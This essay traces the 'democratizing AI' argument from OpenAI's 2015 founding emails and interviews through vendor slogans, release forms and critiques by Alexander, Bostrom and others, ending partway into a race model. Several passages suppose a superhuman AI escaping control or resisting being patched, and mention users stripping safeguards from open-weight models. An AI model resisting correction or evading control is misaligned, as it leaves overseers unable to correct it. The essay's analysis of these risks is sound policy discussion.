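# "Democratizing AI": The Claim That Spreading Powerful AI Prevents Concentrated Power, from OpenAI's Founding in 2015 to Public AI Proposals

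## What does "democratizing AI" mean, and what is it supposed to prevent?

"Democratizing AI" can mean letting more people use artificial intelligence, help develop it, share in its benefits, or have a say in decisions about it. Companies and researchers have used the phrase in all four senses since the mid-2010s, often without saying which they meant. Its most ambitious use rests on the distribution argument, the claim that if many people hold powerful AI, no single company, government or person can use it to dominate the rest.

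The argument for democratizing AI starts from the fear that one actor will hold AI far stronger than anyone else's and impose its will because nobody else can resist. Elon Musk made this case in a conversation with Sam Altman, then his co-chair at OpenAI, a non-profit AI laboratory that had opened the previous December. In the conversation, published as *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future* (Altman 2016), Musk hoped for a "democratization of AI technology" that would leave no company or small group in control of advanced AI. He worried mainly that the owner of such an AI would use it badly, or that a dictator or a foreign intelligence agency would steal it from an owner who meant well. He was less worried, at least at the outset, that an AI would act against people of its own accord. On this view, a well-meaning owner is little comfort, because the AI is still worth stealing. Musk gave this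 as the reason for founding OpenAI, but he called wide distribution only the best of the available alternatives. He thought it also required a fast link between brain and computer, so that anyone who wished could merge with AI.

How seriously to take the fear depends on how far ahead one actor could get, and for how long. The debate is usually about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, or superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human across nearly all of it. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Few organisations can build one, largely because of the compute it takes, meaning the computing power used to train and run models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts developers' announced data-centre investments at hundreds of billions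 of dollars. If progress is gradual, rivals may catch up with a leader. In a hard takeoff, a very rapid jump from modest AI to superintelligence, they would have no time to respond, and a small lead could become permanent.

In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) wrote that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" and discussed future machines that might match people at virtually every intellectual task. The announcement does not contain the word "democratize", which appeared the following year, when the software industry was adopting it for a rather different purpose.

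### A slogan for cloud software

Altman published the Musk interview on 15 September 2016. Four days later, Demand Gen Report's *Salesforce Unveils Einstein AI Across CRM Cloud* (2016) quoted John Ball, an executive at the business-software company Salesforce, saying "We're democratizing AI". Ball meant that customers would benefit from AI without hiring a data scientist.

A week after that, Microsoft's chief executive told a conference in Atlanta that the company had set itself "a goal of democratizing AI" (Nadella, 2016, *Satya Nadella: Microsoft Ignite 2016*). Nadella compared the moment to the invention of printing, saying that the world had about 30,000 books before the press and 12 million fifty years later. Technology had spread information in this way, he argued, and would now spread intelligence. The plan had four parts: a digital assistant called Cortana, AI features in applications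 such as Office 365, ready-made AI services for software developers, and the computing infrastructure to support them. On a web page titled *Democratizing AI*, Microsoft promised to take AI "from the ivory towers and make it accessible for all", and to open what it called the world's most powerful AI supercomputer to anyone through its cloud.

Google followed in March 2017. Fei-Fei Li, then chief scientist for AI at Google's cloud business, defined the goal in *Welcome Kaggle to Google Cloud* (2017) as lowering "the barriers of entry to AI" for developers, users and enterprises. That day the company announced a service that finds objects in videos, a managed system on which businesses could train their own models using Google's computers, and upgrades to several similar products (*Announcing Google Cloud Video Intelligence API, and more Cloud Machine Learning updates*, 2017). Petersen (2017),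 in *Google Joins Chorus of Cloud Companies Promising to Democratize AI*, described Li speaking in front of a backdrop that read "Democratizing AI" and remarked on how often the big cloud vendors were now using the term.

The vendors sometimes voiced a concern similar to Musk's. VentureBeat (2018) quoted Li saying that AI "doesn't belong to just a few tech giants in Silicon Valley", and that those companies had a duty to work with and include everybody. But their products did not change who owned and controlled the AI. Every business renting its AI from one cloud company would almost perfectly fulfil the aim of the 2016 and 2017 product launches, but would also be close to the outcome Musk feared.

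Researchers have used the word no more precisely than marketers. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examined its use in papers on machine learning and language processing, and found that 59% did not say how the democratizing would come about and 75% did not say what it was for. Where papers did state a goal, it was mainly access and use, particularly for people without expertise. These figures depend on the judgement of one author, who read and labelled the relevant passages, but they are lopsided enough that some labelling errors would not change the overall finding.

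### Four things to widen

AI policy researcher Elizabeth Seger has the most useful breakdown of the term. Her post *What Do We Mean When We Talk About "AI Democratisation"?*, which condenses a longer 2023 paper, separates four meanings.

Democratizing *use* means making AI cheap and easy enough for a wide range of people to use. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably still less than 10% does in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Democratizing *development* means helping more people design and build AI, whether by giving them models to modify, tools that require no programming, or models small enough to need little compute. Democratizing *benefits* mostly means sharing the profits from AI more widely, which could happen through the state, philanthropy or the market. Seger quotes Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer,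 who said it would be a failure if most of the value from AI went to a handful of companies on the American West Coast. Democratizing *governance* means giving more people influence over whether, how and by whom AI should be built, used and shared.

AI can be democratic in one of these senses and not in another, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose one firm offers an excellent chatbot free to everyone in the world, making use about as democratic as it could be. Development is closed, because nobody outside the firm can examine or alter the model. The benefits are only partly shared, since users get free help but the advertising income goes to the firm's shareholders. The firm alone decides what the chatbot will refuse to discuss, and next month it could start charging or withdraw the service from a whole country. If a citizens' assembly with binding powers then ordered the firm to keep the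 chatbot away from children, governance would become more democratic, but use would become less so.

Seger points out that democracies routinely restrict access, with speed limits, gun laws and rules on medicines. Widening the use, development or benefits of AI gives more people access to it. Widening governance changes how decisions about AI are made, and people following a fair procedure may well decide that fewer people should have access.

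Seger's real-world example is Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. It let anyone download the model, and its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, said the company trusted the community more than any "centralised, unelected entity". This allowed many more people to build on the model, but a single unelected company had decided for everyone to release a technology that people could also use to make fake and damaging images of real individuals. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues go further in *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), arguing that effectively democratizing AI requires democratic governance. They count two companies' public consultations, Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, as initial steps.

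A defender of the distribution argument need not accept this. Musk's version relies on many holders of strong AI, none able to overpower the others. That balance could exist without voting or any other common procedure, much as a market can have many sellers who make no collective decisions. But the holders must control the AI themselves, and free use of another company's chatbot looks like weak protection against that company.

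OpenAI's present position draws on two of the four meanings. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) lists "Democratization" first of five principles, and it covers both access for everyone and key decisions made "via democratic processes". He presents two possible futures, one in which a few companies control superintelligence and one in which people hold power in a decentralized way. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that this omits a third option, many competing providers. If OpenAI offers only access, it can remain a central supplier and still describe the result as decentralization. The criticism seems fair as far as access goes. The promise about decisions would answer part of it, but Altman's essay does not name a process by which anyone outside the laboratories would make them.

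### What the provider can take back

Whether access to a model gives people any independence from its provider depends a good deal on whether the provider can withdraw that access. This in turn depends largely on who has the model's weights, which *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes as the numerical parameters that define its behaviour. Producing the weights takes very expensive training, but they are stored as a file, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model.

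*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges release options on a six-level scale, from systems that no one outside the developer can access to systems whose components are all public. The table adapts that scale by adding published research and omitting closed systems, which distribute nothing.

| Form of distribution | What the recipient can do | What the provider can still take back |
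|---|---|---|
| Published research | Learn the method and, with enough data and compute, build a similar model | Nothing already published; it can stop publishing |
| Open source in the strict sense (code, weights and training data) | Run, change, study and rebuild the model | Nothing already released |
| Open weights | Download, run and modify the model, but not rebuild it from scratch | No copies; it can keep later models closed |
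| Gated download | The same, for approved applicants only | Approval of new applicants, but not copies already out |
| Access through an API (a connection between programs) | Build the model into other software, and sometimes adjust it | All of it: the provider can monitor, limit or cut off use |
| Hosted access through a website or app | Type requests and receive answers | All of it, including the features and the price |

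In 2015, OpenAI promised to share its work through published research. It said it would encourage its staff to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. A published paper cannot be recalled, but readers without compute gain only knowledge from it, not a model. Developers can also make a paper less useful by omitting details. Solaiman lists training code and configuration settings among the components that make replication easier, and says the reasons for withholding them include competition, intellectual property and fear of misuse.

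Companies often describe open-weight models as "open source", which overstates what they release. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) distinguishes fully open models, whose training data and other components are all public, from downloadable models whose developers withhold some components. The difference matters for power as well as transparency, because someone with only the weights can keep and adapt the current model indefinitely but still depends on the developer, or another well-funded laboratory, for the next one.

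It is hard to take control of a model away from someone who holds its open weights. Licences can forbid certain uses, but Özcan and colleagues doubt that developers can enforce them, and cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban. Users can also trivially disable external safeguards such as content filters, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The same document credits open-weight models with decentralizing power. Open weights have both effects because the developer cannot switch the model off for any user, whether a dissident or a criminal.

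Two things limit the independence that open weights bring. Solaiman notes that ordinary consumer hardware is unlikely to run large and powerful models, so someone who has the weights may still have to rent someone else's computers. And according to the Singapore document, advanced open-weight models are several months behind the best closed ones. That gap may be harmless in ordinary times but would matter a great deal in a hard takeoff.

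With hosted access and APIs, the model never leaves the provider's machines. The researcher Toby Shevlane developed this into a policy called "structured access", which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises as offering capabilities through a controlled interface, so that the developer can enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access. These powers appeal to people worried about misuse but concern those worried about the provider. The provider need not be a company, however. In *Policy 101*, Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir propose "public AI", in which public bodies own and run some of the computing power, data and models.

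Developers can also move between these forms. In a staged release, a developer publishes a model in steps and watches for misuse in between. OpenAI did this in 2019 with its language model GPT-2, releasing four sizes over nine months. Stability AI planned a similar release for Stable Diffusion in 2022, with hosted access first and the weights later, but Solaiman records that the weights leaked after 12 days. A provider can make a hosted model open at any time, deliberately or by accident, but it cannot undo the change.

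The developer chooses the form of nearly all these arrangements. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* criticizes existing graded-release schemes, including structured access, for this and proposes that regulators decide who gets which level of access.

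## Why did OpenAI's founders think wide distribution would be safer?

Sam Altman proposed the laboratory that became OpenAI about a month before he offered wide distribution as a reason for creating it. On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project" for AI, in which the technology would belong to the world through some kind of non-profit and the researchers would be paid like start-up employees if the project worked. Musk replied that the idea was probably worth a conversation.

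The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of emails that became public through Musk's lawsuit and two OpenAI blog posts in 2024. Musk and OpenAI were opponents by then, and each had reason to release the emails that helped its own case, so the collection is probably biased. But the 2015 emails were written before the dispute, so they are better evidence of what the founders thought than most of what either side has said since.

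Altman's fuller proposal, on 24 June, is the earliest email in the collection to connect safety with spreading AI. The laboratory would try to build the first general AI and then use it to empower individuals, which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". Musk replied the same night, "Agree on all".

Altman did not say why the distributed version seemed safest, and the rest of his plan was much less distributed. Whoever creates the first general AI is its only holder, at least for a while. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", five people would decide doubtful cases, and the group would keep discussing what to open-source. Altman was proposing to widen the use of AI, and perhaps its benefits, while leaving ownership and decisions with a handful of people.

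### Drafting the key sentence

Musk sent Altman a draft of the announcement's opening on 8 December 2015, three days before the launch, and Altman sent back a shorter version about an hour later. Both men wrote that they wanted to spread AI technology "as broadly as possible" and avoid concentrated power. Altman left out Musk's hope that AI would evolve toward "the future desired by the sum of humanity", the only phrase in either draft suggesting that people might choose anything collectively.

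| Text | Wording about distribution | Does it name concentrated power? |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's draft, 8 December 2015 | Disseminate AI technology "as broadly as possible" | Yes: power should be "not overly concentrated" |
| Altman's draft, 8 December 2015 | Disseminating it "as broadly as possible" | Yes: AI should not be "in the hands of the few" |
| Press release, 11 December 2015 | "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely" | No |
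| OpenAI's website in 2026 | "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" | No |

The announcement kept the idea from both drafts that AI should extend individual human wills, but it dropped the warning about concentration. Readers had to infer what wide distribution was meant to prevent.

The sentence also exists in two versions. The OpenAI press release that the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit concerned with risks from AI) reprinted on 11 December 2015 includes the words "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words from OpenAI's website a day later. On OpenAI's own page, still dated 11 December 2015, the sentence now ends "as possible".

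The shorter wording is nearly as old as the longer one. The blogger Scott Alexander quoted it on 17 December in *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay attacking OpenAI's plan. *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015), a Kurzweil Library item dated 11 December, also quotes it. If that date and quotation are both reliable, both wordings circulated from the first day. Otherwise, OpenAI most likely shortened the sentence between 12 and 17 December. Neither OpenAI's page nor the emails explain the difference.

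Without "safely", the sentence's only limit is what is possible, so OpenAI would break its word by withholding a dangerous system that it could release. But the founders had kept a similar condition in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, dated 8 December. As quoted by Musk (2024) in *Complaint*, the certificate commits the company to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The words "when applicable" give OpenAI broad discretion over when to do so.

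The later change of wording to "benefits" probably matters more. In *OpenAI technical goals*, OpenAI (2016) described its mission as spreading "AI's benefits" as widely and evenly as possible, and Musk's *First Amended Complaint* (2024) quotes the same phrase from OpenAI's filing for charitable status in California. A laboratory can share the benefits of an AI without letting anyone else use it, so sharing benefits does not give many people AI strong enough to resist a dominant actor.

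OpenAI's announcement also argued that, because nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive, it would be important to have a leading research institution able to "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". This is an argument for having a trustworthy leader, and it would apply equally to one that shared very little.

### Many AIs against "Dr. Evil"

Musk and Altman explained their reasoning more fully in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy that December. Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* quotes the interview at length. Musk said that some people favoured many AIs and others a small number, and that "probably many is good". Altman wanted AI that would empower individuals and be free for everyone, rather than "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human".

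When Levy asked whether OpenAI's work could surpass human intelligence, Altman said he expected it would, but that everyone would be able to use it instead of "just Google". The group would make anything it developed available to all, but people who adapted it would not have to share what they made. A company with more money and computers than OpenAI could therefore take the free work, add private improvements and stay ahead of everyone who had only the free version.

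Levy then asked whether OpenAI would be empowering him if he were "Dr. Evil". Musk said the founders had debated this question quite a bit. Altman said humanity copes with its Dr. Evils because most people are good and can collectively contain the rest. He thought it far more likely that "many, many AIs" would similarly stop the occasional bad actor than that things would go well with one AI a billion times more powerful than anything else. If that one AI went "off the rails" or Dr. Evil got hold of it, he argued, there would be nothing to counteract it.

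Altman gave the clearest statement of the distribution argument from the founding period. He accepted that some people would misuse AI, and claimed only that the world could survive misuse better if others had AI too. He argued that other AIs would also help protect against an AI that went wrong without anyone intending harm.

Altman's promise to make everything available went further than his private plans. Three weeks earlier he had proposed to Musk that OpenAI should need its board's consent to release technology that might endanger humanity. Andrej Karpathy, one of the founding researchers, was also more guarded in an interview that month for *Inside OpenAI* (Fan, 2015). When Fan asked what would happen if OpenAI found an algorithm that could lead to superintelligence, Karpathy compared the case to the gene-editing tool CRISPR, whose risks scientists had just met in Washington to discuss,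 and said "we'd have to talk about it". He said OpenAI would share by default but had no obligation to share everything, and in that sense he thought its name was a misnomer.

### The premises

No founder laid out the reasoning step by step. Based on the emails and interviews from 2015 and 2016, it seems to depend on five premises.

1. *Someone will build powerful AI whatever the founders do.* They assumed this. Altman told Musk in May 2015 that he had been thinking about the question a lot, but gave no reasons for his answer. He had not given up on governments, since he and Musk had spent part of that spring on an open letter asking the United States government to regulate AI. He seems to have thought that regulation could make AI safer but could not prevent it.

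2. *The worst case is for one actor to hold it alone.* The founders argued for this more than for anything else. Karpathy's reason was incentives: what pays a large company is not necessarily good for humanity, so even a 1% chance of a dramatic breakthrough sounded frightening if a few companies had a monopoly on the technology. Altman's was the lack of any counterweight, and Musk later added the risk of theft. They had much less to say about the cases in between, such as half a dozen companies of similar strength, which would also deny any one of them a monopoly.

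3. *Most people are good.* They assumed this too. Altman took it from ordinary life, where it is plausible enough, but ordinary life also has police and courts, and a lone criminal usually has limited means. His analogy gives the credit to people's goodness and does not ask how much of it belongs to those institutions. A population of well-meaning AI owners would still need some way to notice an attack and act together, and the founders did not describe one.

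4. *Many AIs of similar strength can contain a bad one.* For this they had an argument, though a thin one, in Altman's comparison with human society. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, put the condition more carefully in March 2016, in a draft answer to a fact-checker at the magazine Wired. Many agents "with about the same capabilities" could keep a bad actor in check, Brockman wrote, adding that he would not claim to have all the answers. He did not explain how the capabilities would come to be about the same.

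5. *People remain in command of their AIs.* They assumed this, and the announcement's phrase about AI as an extension of individual human wills depends on it. Karpathy told Fan that OpenAI was not then actively working on AI safety and that much of its planned research looked conventional. Musk did offer an answer in his 2016 interview with Altman: the merger of people with AI that he hoped for would also solve the control problem, because "we are the AI, collectively". But the brain link it depended on did not exist.

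If all five hold, spreading AI is safer than leaving it to one owner. The argument's weakest assumption is that the AIs would be equally strong. OpenAI planned to give away its research, but research makes its readers equal only if ideas are what they lack. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, believed in early 2016 that ideas were the main shortage. In an email that OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, he told Musk that nobody could yet build AI because the key ideas were missing. He wrote that powerful ideas came from top people, and that massive clusters of computers helped but mattered less. On that view, free papers would do a great deal to make the AIs equally strong.

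Sutskever soon changed his view of how much computing power a laboratory needed. In June 2017 he told Musk that the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to compete had grown 10 to 100 times larger. He explained that a big cluster had previously let Google run more experiments than a university, but not larger ones, and that Google could now run a single large experiment 100 times faster. Well-intentioned people with the same papers but a hundredth of the machines could therefore no longer act as a counterweight to Google.

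Keeping AIs equally strong also depends on gradual progress, and the founding team was again less confident about this than its conclusion required. Karpathy was reassured that the field had, in his view, advanced in fast and accelerating steps, without sudden "eureka" breakthroughs. Yet he also told Fan that AI at the level of a chimpanzee should worry people as much as AI at the human level. Evolution had gone from chimps to humans very quickly, and he suspected that researchers might overshoot human intelligence just as easily. A jump like that would leave little time for other people's AIs to catch up.

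Musk has since described advanced AI in a way that fits poorly with the founding idea of AI as an extension of individual human wills. Testifying in 2026, he compared it to a very smart child whose parents can instil good values but cannot control it once it has grown up, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). His testimony is not evidence of what he believed in 2015. But if he is right that people cannot control advanced AI, distributing it widely would not extend their wills.

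Karpathy made a case for OpenAI that needs fewer of these premises. He described its influence over the field as a "lesser evil", and asked Fan whether, if there was a small chance of something drastic happening in AI research, people would rather it happened inside a company with a monopoly or inside a non-profit. This argument does not require most people to be good, or AIs to police one another, but it only gives a reason to prefer one kind of owner, not to hand AI to everyone. The founders moved between the two arguments without remarking on the difference, although a laboratory that wants many equals should help others catch up, while one that considers itself the best available owner should try to stay ahead.

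### Google, DeepMind and the need to hire

The founders were also worried about one owner in particular, Google. According to Musk's legal complaint, his worry began in 2012, when he met Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. By Musk's account, he warned Google's co-founder Larry Page the next year that AI might replace humanity, and Page answered that this would be the next stage of evolution and accused him of being a "specist", biased towards his own species. When Musk learned at the end of 2013 that Google meant to buy DeepMind, he and the investor Luke Nosek tried to raise the money to buy it first but failed. Google acquired the company in 2014.

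Musk told much the same story in court in April 2026, tracing OpenAI's existence to Page's insult, as Fortune (2026) reported. *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, from the news site Emirates 24/7, quotes his explanation for the choice of structure, which was that the opposite of Google would be "An open-source nonprofit." All this is the account of one party to a lawsuit. He lost the case when the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

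The emails confirm the rivalry, whatever Page said. In February 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and said it had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The same week he guessed that its chance of creating what he called a deep mind would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He feared concentrated power in particular hands. If the attempt to buy DeepMind had succeeded, the leading laboratory would have moved from one wealthy owner to another, which suggests that Musk's first objection was to Google and that the case for spreading power among many holders came later.

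Hiring gave the founders another reason to promise openness. Brockman told Musk in November 2015 that the announcement should appeal mainly to the researchers they wanted to recruit. He hoped OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group, which he called the best way to become a leading research institution. Musk also wanted the public's support, but when he sent his draft on 8 December, he told Altman that the "whole point of this release is to attract top talent". The sentence about distributing AI was therefore also meant to help with recruitment.

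OpenAI needed something to offer besides money. Its first salary offers were $175,000 a year. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to the whole team, and the next day OpenAI raised everyone's pay by $100,000 and asked them to promise to ignore other offers. The following February, Brockman wrote to Musk that one researcher had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI laboratory, and that another was earning $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock at Google.

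OpenAI could offer more freedom to publish than those companies could. Karpathy told Fan that he had got into trouble at other companies for sharing too much and really enjoyed being able to share at OpenAI. He also said that non-profit status gave the team the moral high ground, "which is nice", and brought in offers of help and computing power from dozens of places. In January 2016 Sutskever, too, named recruitment as a reason for sharing research in the short and possibly medium term.

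OpenAI's founders chose the size of the project partly for how it would look. In *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, OpenAI (2024) recounts that Altman and Brockman first planned to raise $100 million. Musk urged a much bigger figure "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever others did not. The announcement reported commitments of $1 billion. By OpenAI's count, the non-profit later raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

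In a blog post in February 2015, three months before he proposed the laboratory, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Musk's lawyers later alleged that Altman had only pretended to share Musk's fears to get his money, but the post, which appears in Musk's own complaint, is some evidence that Altman's worry about AI was sincere. It does not show that he already believed wide distribution was the remedy. Musk's belief in distribution is easier to document. In April 2016 he wrote to an aide that AI's power should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person", and that this was why they had created OpenAI.

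In 2015, publishing helped OpenAI recruit and set it apart from Google, and the lab did not yet have anything dangerous to withhold. The founders' early openness is therefore weak evidence that they would act on their argument that wide distribution was safer, although their mixed motives do not make that argument insincere.

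## Why did critics call it proliferation?

Proliferation means the spread of a dangerous capability to more actors, and people mostly use the word for nuclear weapons. Six days after OpenAI launched, Scott Alexander compared its plan to publishing instructions for a bomb. His essay, *Should AI Be Open?*, contains early versions of most of later critics' objections. Sutskever answered it in a private email the next month.

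Alexander begins with a parable. Suppose that in 1920 a group of rich and educated people foresee the atomic bomb and fear that the first country to own one will rule the world. They set up their own research project and grow more worried when they learn that bombs need uranium, which is so scarce that one country could control the supply. Their physicists then discover a bomb that needs no uranium and can be made from the parts of a Model T engine, but it destroys a whole hemisphere if the builder makes a mistake. The group sends instructions to every household, satisfied that nobody can now monopolise atomic weapons, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

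In Alexander's story, the households can destroy the world by mistake, without anyone being malicious, even though the group has fully achieved its aim of preventing a monopoly. He is challenging the founders' premise that the worst case is for one actor to hold powerful AI alone.

Alexander stipulated how the bomb fails, so the parable does not show that AI resembles such a bomb. Altman could also have answered that one AI can protect people from another, which a homemade bomb cannot do. The comparison holds only if an ordinary mistake with AI could be catastrophic and other people's AIs would not help, and Alexander spends most of the essay trying to give reasons to believe this.

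### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

In his answer about "Dr. Evil", Altman had assumed that a villain could make a powerful AI do what he wanted. Alexander thought this was far too hopeful. He wrote that if Dr. Evil managed to use a superintelligence, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", since at least somebody would be in control of it.

Alexander proposed a different pair of characters. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could escape control, and will test one for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral just wants to finish first. Testing takes years, so Dr. Amoral wins if the two start out equal. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would understand the stakes and join Dr. Good, but publication removes that advantage. Dr. Good's team works out how to build the AI and waits to turn it on, but posts its findings online, and Dr. Amoral uses them to build the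 AI and turns it on right away.

Alexander argued that it is not enough for most people to be good. If everyone can use the best existing designs, the most careless person sets the pace of development, however decent everyone else is.

A defender could reply that plans alone are not enough to run a powerful AI. In the essay, Dr. Amoral puts them "in his supercomputer", and Alexander does not ask how many careless people own one. The essay also ends less confidently than it begins. Alexander had heard from people in the field that several teams were already rushing ahead, and he wondered whether OpenAI was "an act of desperation" by a Dr. Good who needed outside help to keep up. If the careless teams were going to build powerful AI anyway, secrecy would not have allowed much more time for testing. He did not dispute the founders' premise that someone would build powerful AI whatever they did.

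### Takeoff, control and the lesser danger

Alexander next objected to the idea that many AIs of similar strength could contain a bad one, because in a hard takeoff they would not stay similar for long. He argued from evolution, which by his estimate took twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only some tens of thousands more to get from there to nuclear weapons. Researchers who had worked out the basic principles of a cow-level AI might reach human level by simulating more neurons, and superintelligence by simulating ten times as many as that. Giving everyone an AI would then be pointless, since little time would pass between the first useful AI and AIs that nobody could be said to "have" at all.

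He accepted that OpenAI's approach made most sense if progress was slow, because many AIs would then probably be at about the same level and the important question would be who controlled them. So the disagreement was largely about how fast AI would progress, and neither side had good evidence on that in 2015. Karpathy, who was at OpenAI, had much the same worry about AI jumping from chimpanzee to human level.

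The control objection concerns the premise that people will remain in command of their AIs. Alexander pointed out that Google Maps, a simple program with tens of millions of users, still occasionally told people to drive off a cliff. Google could patch it, but an AI more powerful than its makers might resist being patched, and tests on a system as intelligent as a cow might not reveal how a superhuman one would behave. A closed laboratory would face the same problem, but openness makes it worse if a solution takes time, because publishing lets someone else go ahead before the tests are finished.

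Alexander then argued that sole possession was the lesser danger. He went through the things the founders might be afraid of:

- *A commercial monopoly.* Microsoft Windows had once looked unassailable, and then Apple and Google outcompeted its owner.
- *Inequality.* Software costs almost nothing to copy, so poorer people would get AI too, if not the premium version.
- *A company that grows too powerful.* Governments break up or regulate such companies.
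- *A company that could defeat the government.* This would require an AI that overtook the US military before anyone noticed, which is a hard takeoff, and in that case nobody should be giving Dr. Evil the research.
- *A secret takeover by Google.* He thought even this was not on the same scale as human extinction.

He added that the United States had briefly been the only nuclear power and, apart from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, had mostly failed to press its advantage. He concluded that "AI probably shouldn't be open source any more than nukes should".

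This seems to me the weakest part of an otherwise strong essay.

"Government" appears in it mostly as a check on whoever holds the AI and hardly ever as the holder, although Musk's fears included a dictator and a foreign intelligence agency. Microsoft's control of Windows never gave it the power to ignore a court. Even if extinction is worse than tyranny, tyranny could be the greater risk if it is much more likely, so comparing the two risks also requires an estimate of how much openness raises the chance of each.

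### Bostrom on the kinds of openness

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* Alexander had recommended to his readers, was more careful. His paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) treated openness as several separate policies and judged them differently.

| What a developer is open about | Bostrom's assessment |
|---|---|
| Science, algorithms and source code | Good in the near term; later it tightens the race |
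| Data | Much the same, with privacy as an added problem |
| Safety techniques | Good, provided it does not reveal too much else |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed: society can prepare, but rivals may race harder |
| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good, because it builds trust |

He thought openness would bring near-term gains. One person's use of an algorithm does not stop anyone else from using it, so free release spreads current techniques at little cost. A single laboratory that chose to be more open would probably speed up progress. He was less sure about a rule requiring everyone to be open, because it might cut the profits that fund research.

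His long-term worry was that sharing algorithms would make the race to build AI closer. If all developers have the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more of them will be near the front. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to build once the rest of the AI is finished. A developer with a two-year lead can spend six months on it and stay ahead, but one with a two-month lead would fall behind. The same goes for using a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

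Bostrom largely agreed with the founders that openness makes it less likely that one developer captures all the benefits of advanced AI, and more likely that many people's preferences shape the future. In a note, he added that this matters especially to anyone who cares mainly about people alive today, because the wealth at stake could be so vast that getting some share would matter far more to a person than how large the share was.

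But Bostrom doubted that a large number of AIs would keep one another in check. AIs built from the same published code might all have the same flaw. Even if the AIs did balance one another, people might not benefit, just as competition among early humans did little to help other hominid species. He did sketch a version that could work, in which developers give their AIs different goals and the AIs compete for human customers, much as companies do. He thought this would probably need a state strong enough to enforce the law on the AIs.

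He also saw that openness would shift power towards whoever owns the hardware. He considered this a possible advantage, since computing power was fairly widely spread and anyone might make a lucky algorithmic discovery. But this distributes power rather weakly, because it gives people influence over AI roughly in proportion to the wealth and power they already have.

Developers could publish their work while AI is weak and stop when it becomes dangerous. Bostrom thought this might avoid much of the harm from openness, but noted that it undermines the purpose, because nobody can rely on a reversible policy as a promise to share advanced AI.

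Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, had already looked for a compromise, arguing that complete secrecy and complete openness were both really bad. She thought papers and data were useful to other researchers and less dangerous than code, since it is hard to rebuild a system from a paper. She proposed releasing the part of an AGI's code that defines its objective, so that the public could judge that objective, and withholding the part that pursues it. This is a sensible answer to Alexander, but it would let more people scrutinize AI without giving them AI of their own to counterbalance the developer's power.

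### What a rival does to a careful laboratory

Benjamin Hoffman applied the race objection to OpenAI itself in a blog post, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. He wrote that DeepMind had been the standout laboratory, and that with a comfortable lead it could have taken the time to check its work before doing anything dangerous. In his view, OpenAI gave DeepMind a credible competitor and, by publishing its results, made it easier for others to compete, including some who might care less about safety.

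Hoffman thought it more likely that neither laboratory was doing anything relevant to superintelligence. In that case, sharing was good for the world, but OpenAI was drawing money and attention away from people working directly on the control problem. The Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder, had just made its biggest grant ever, to OpenAI. That grant was larger than its recent grants to four AI safety organisations combined.

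Musk would presumably have answered that DeepMind's comfortable lead was the problem. A lead gives a company time to be careful, but also the chance to dominate everyone else. Hoffman trusted DeepMind with that lead mainly because it had put some resources into safety research, which is a weak reason.

The standard model of such a race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which predates OpenAI. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

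A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

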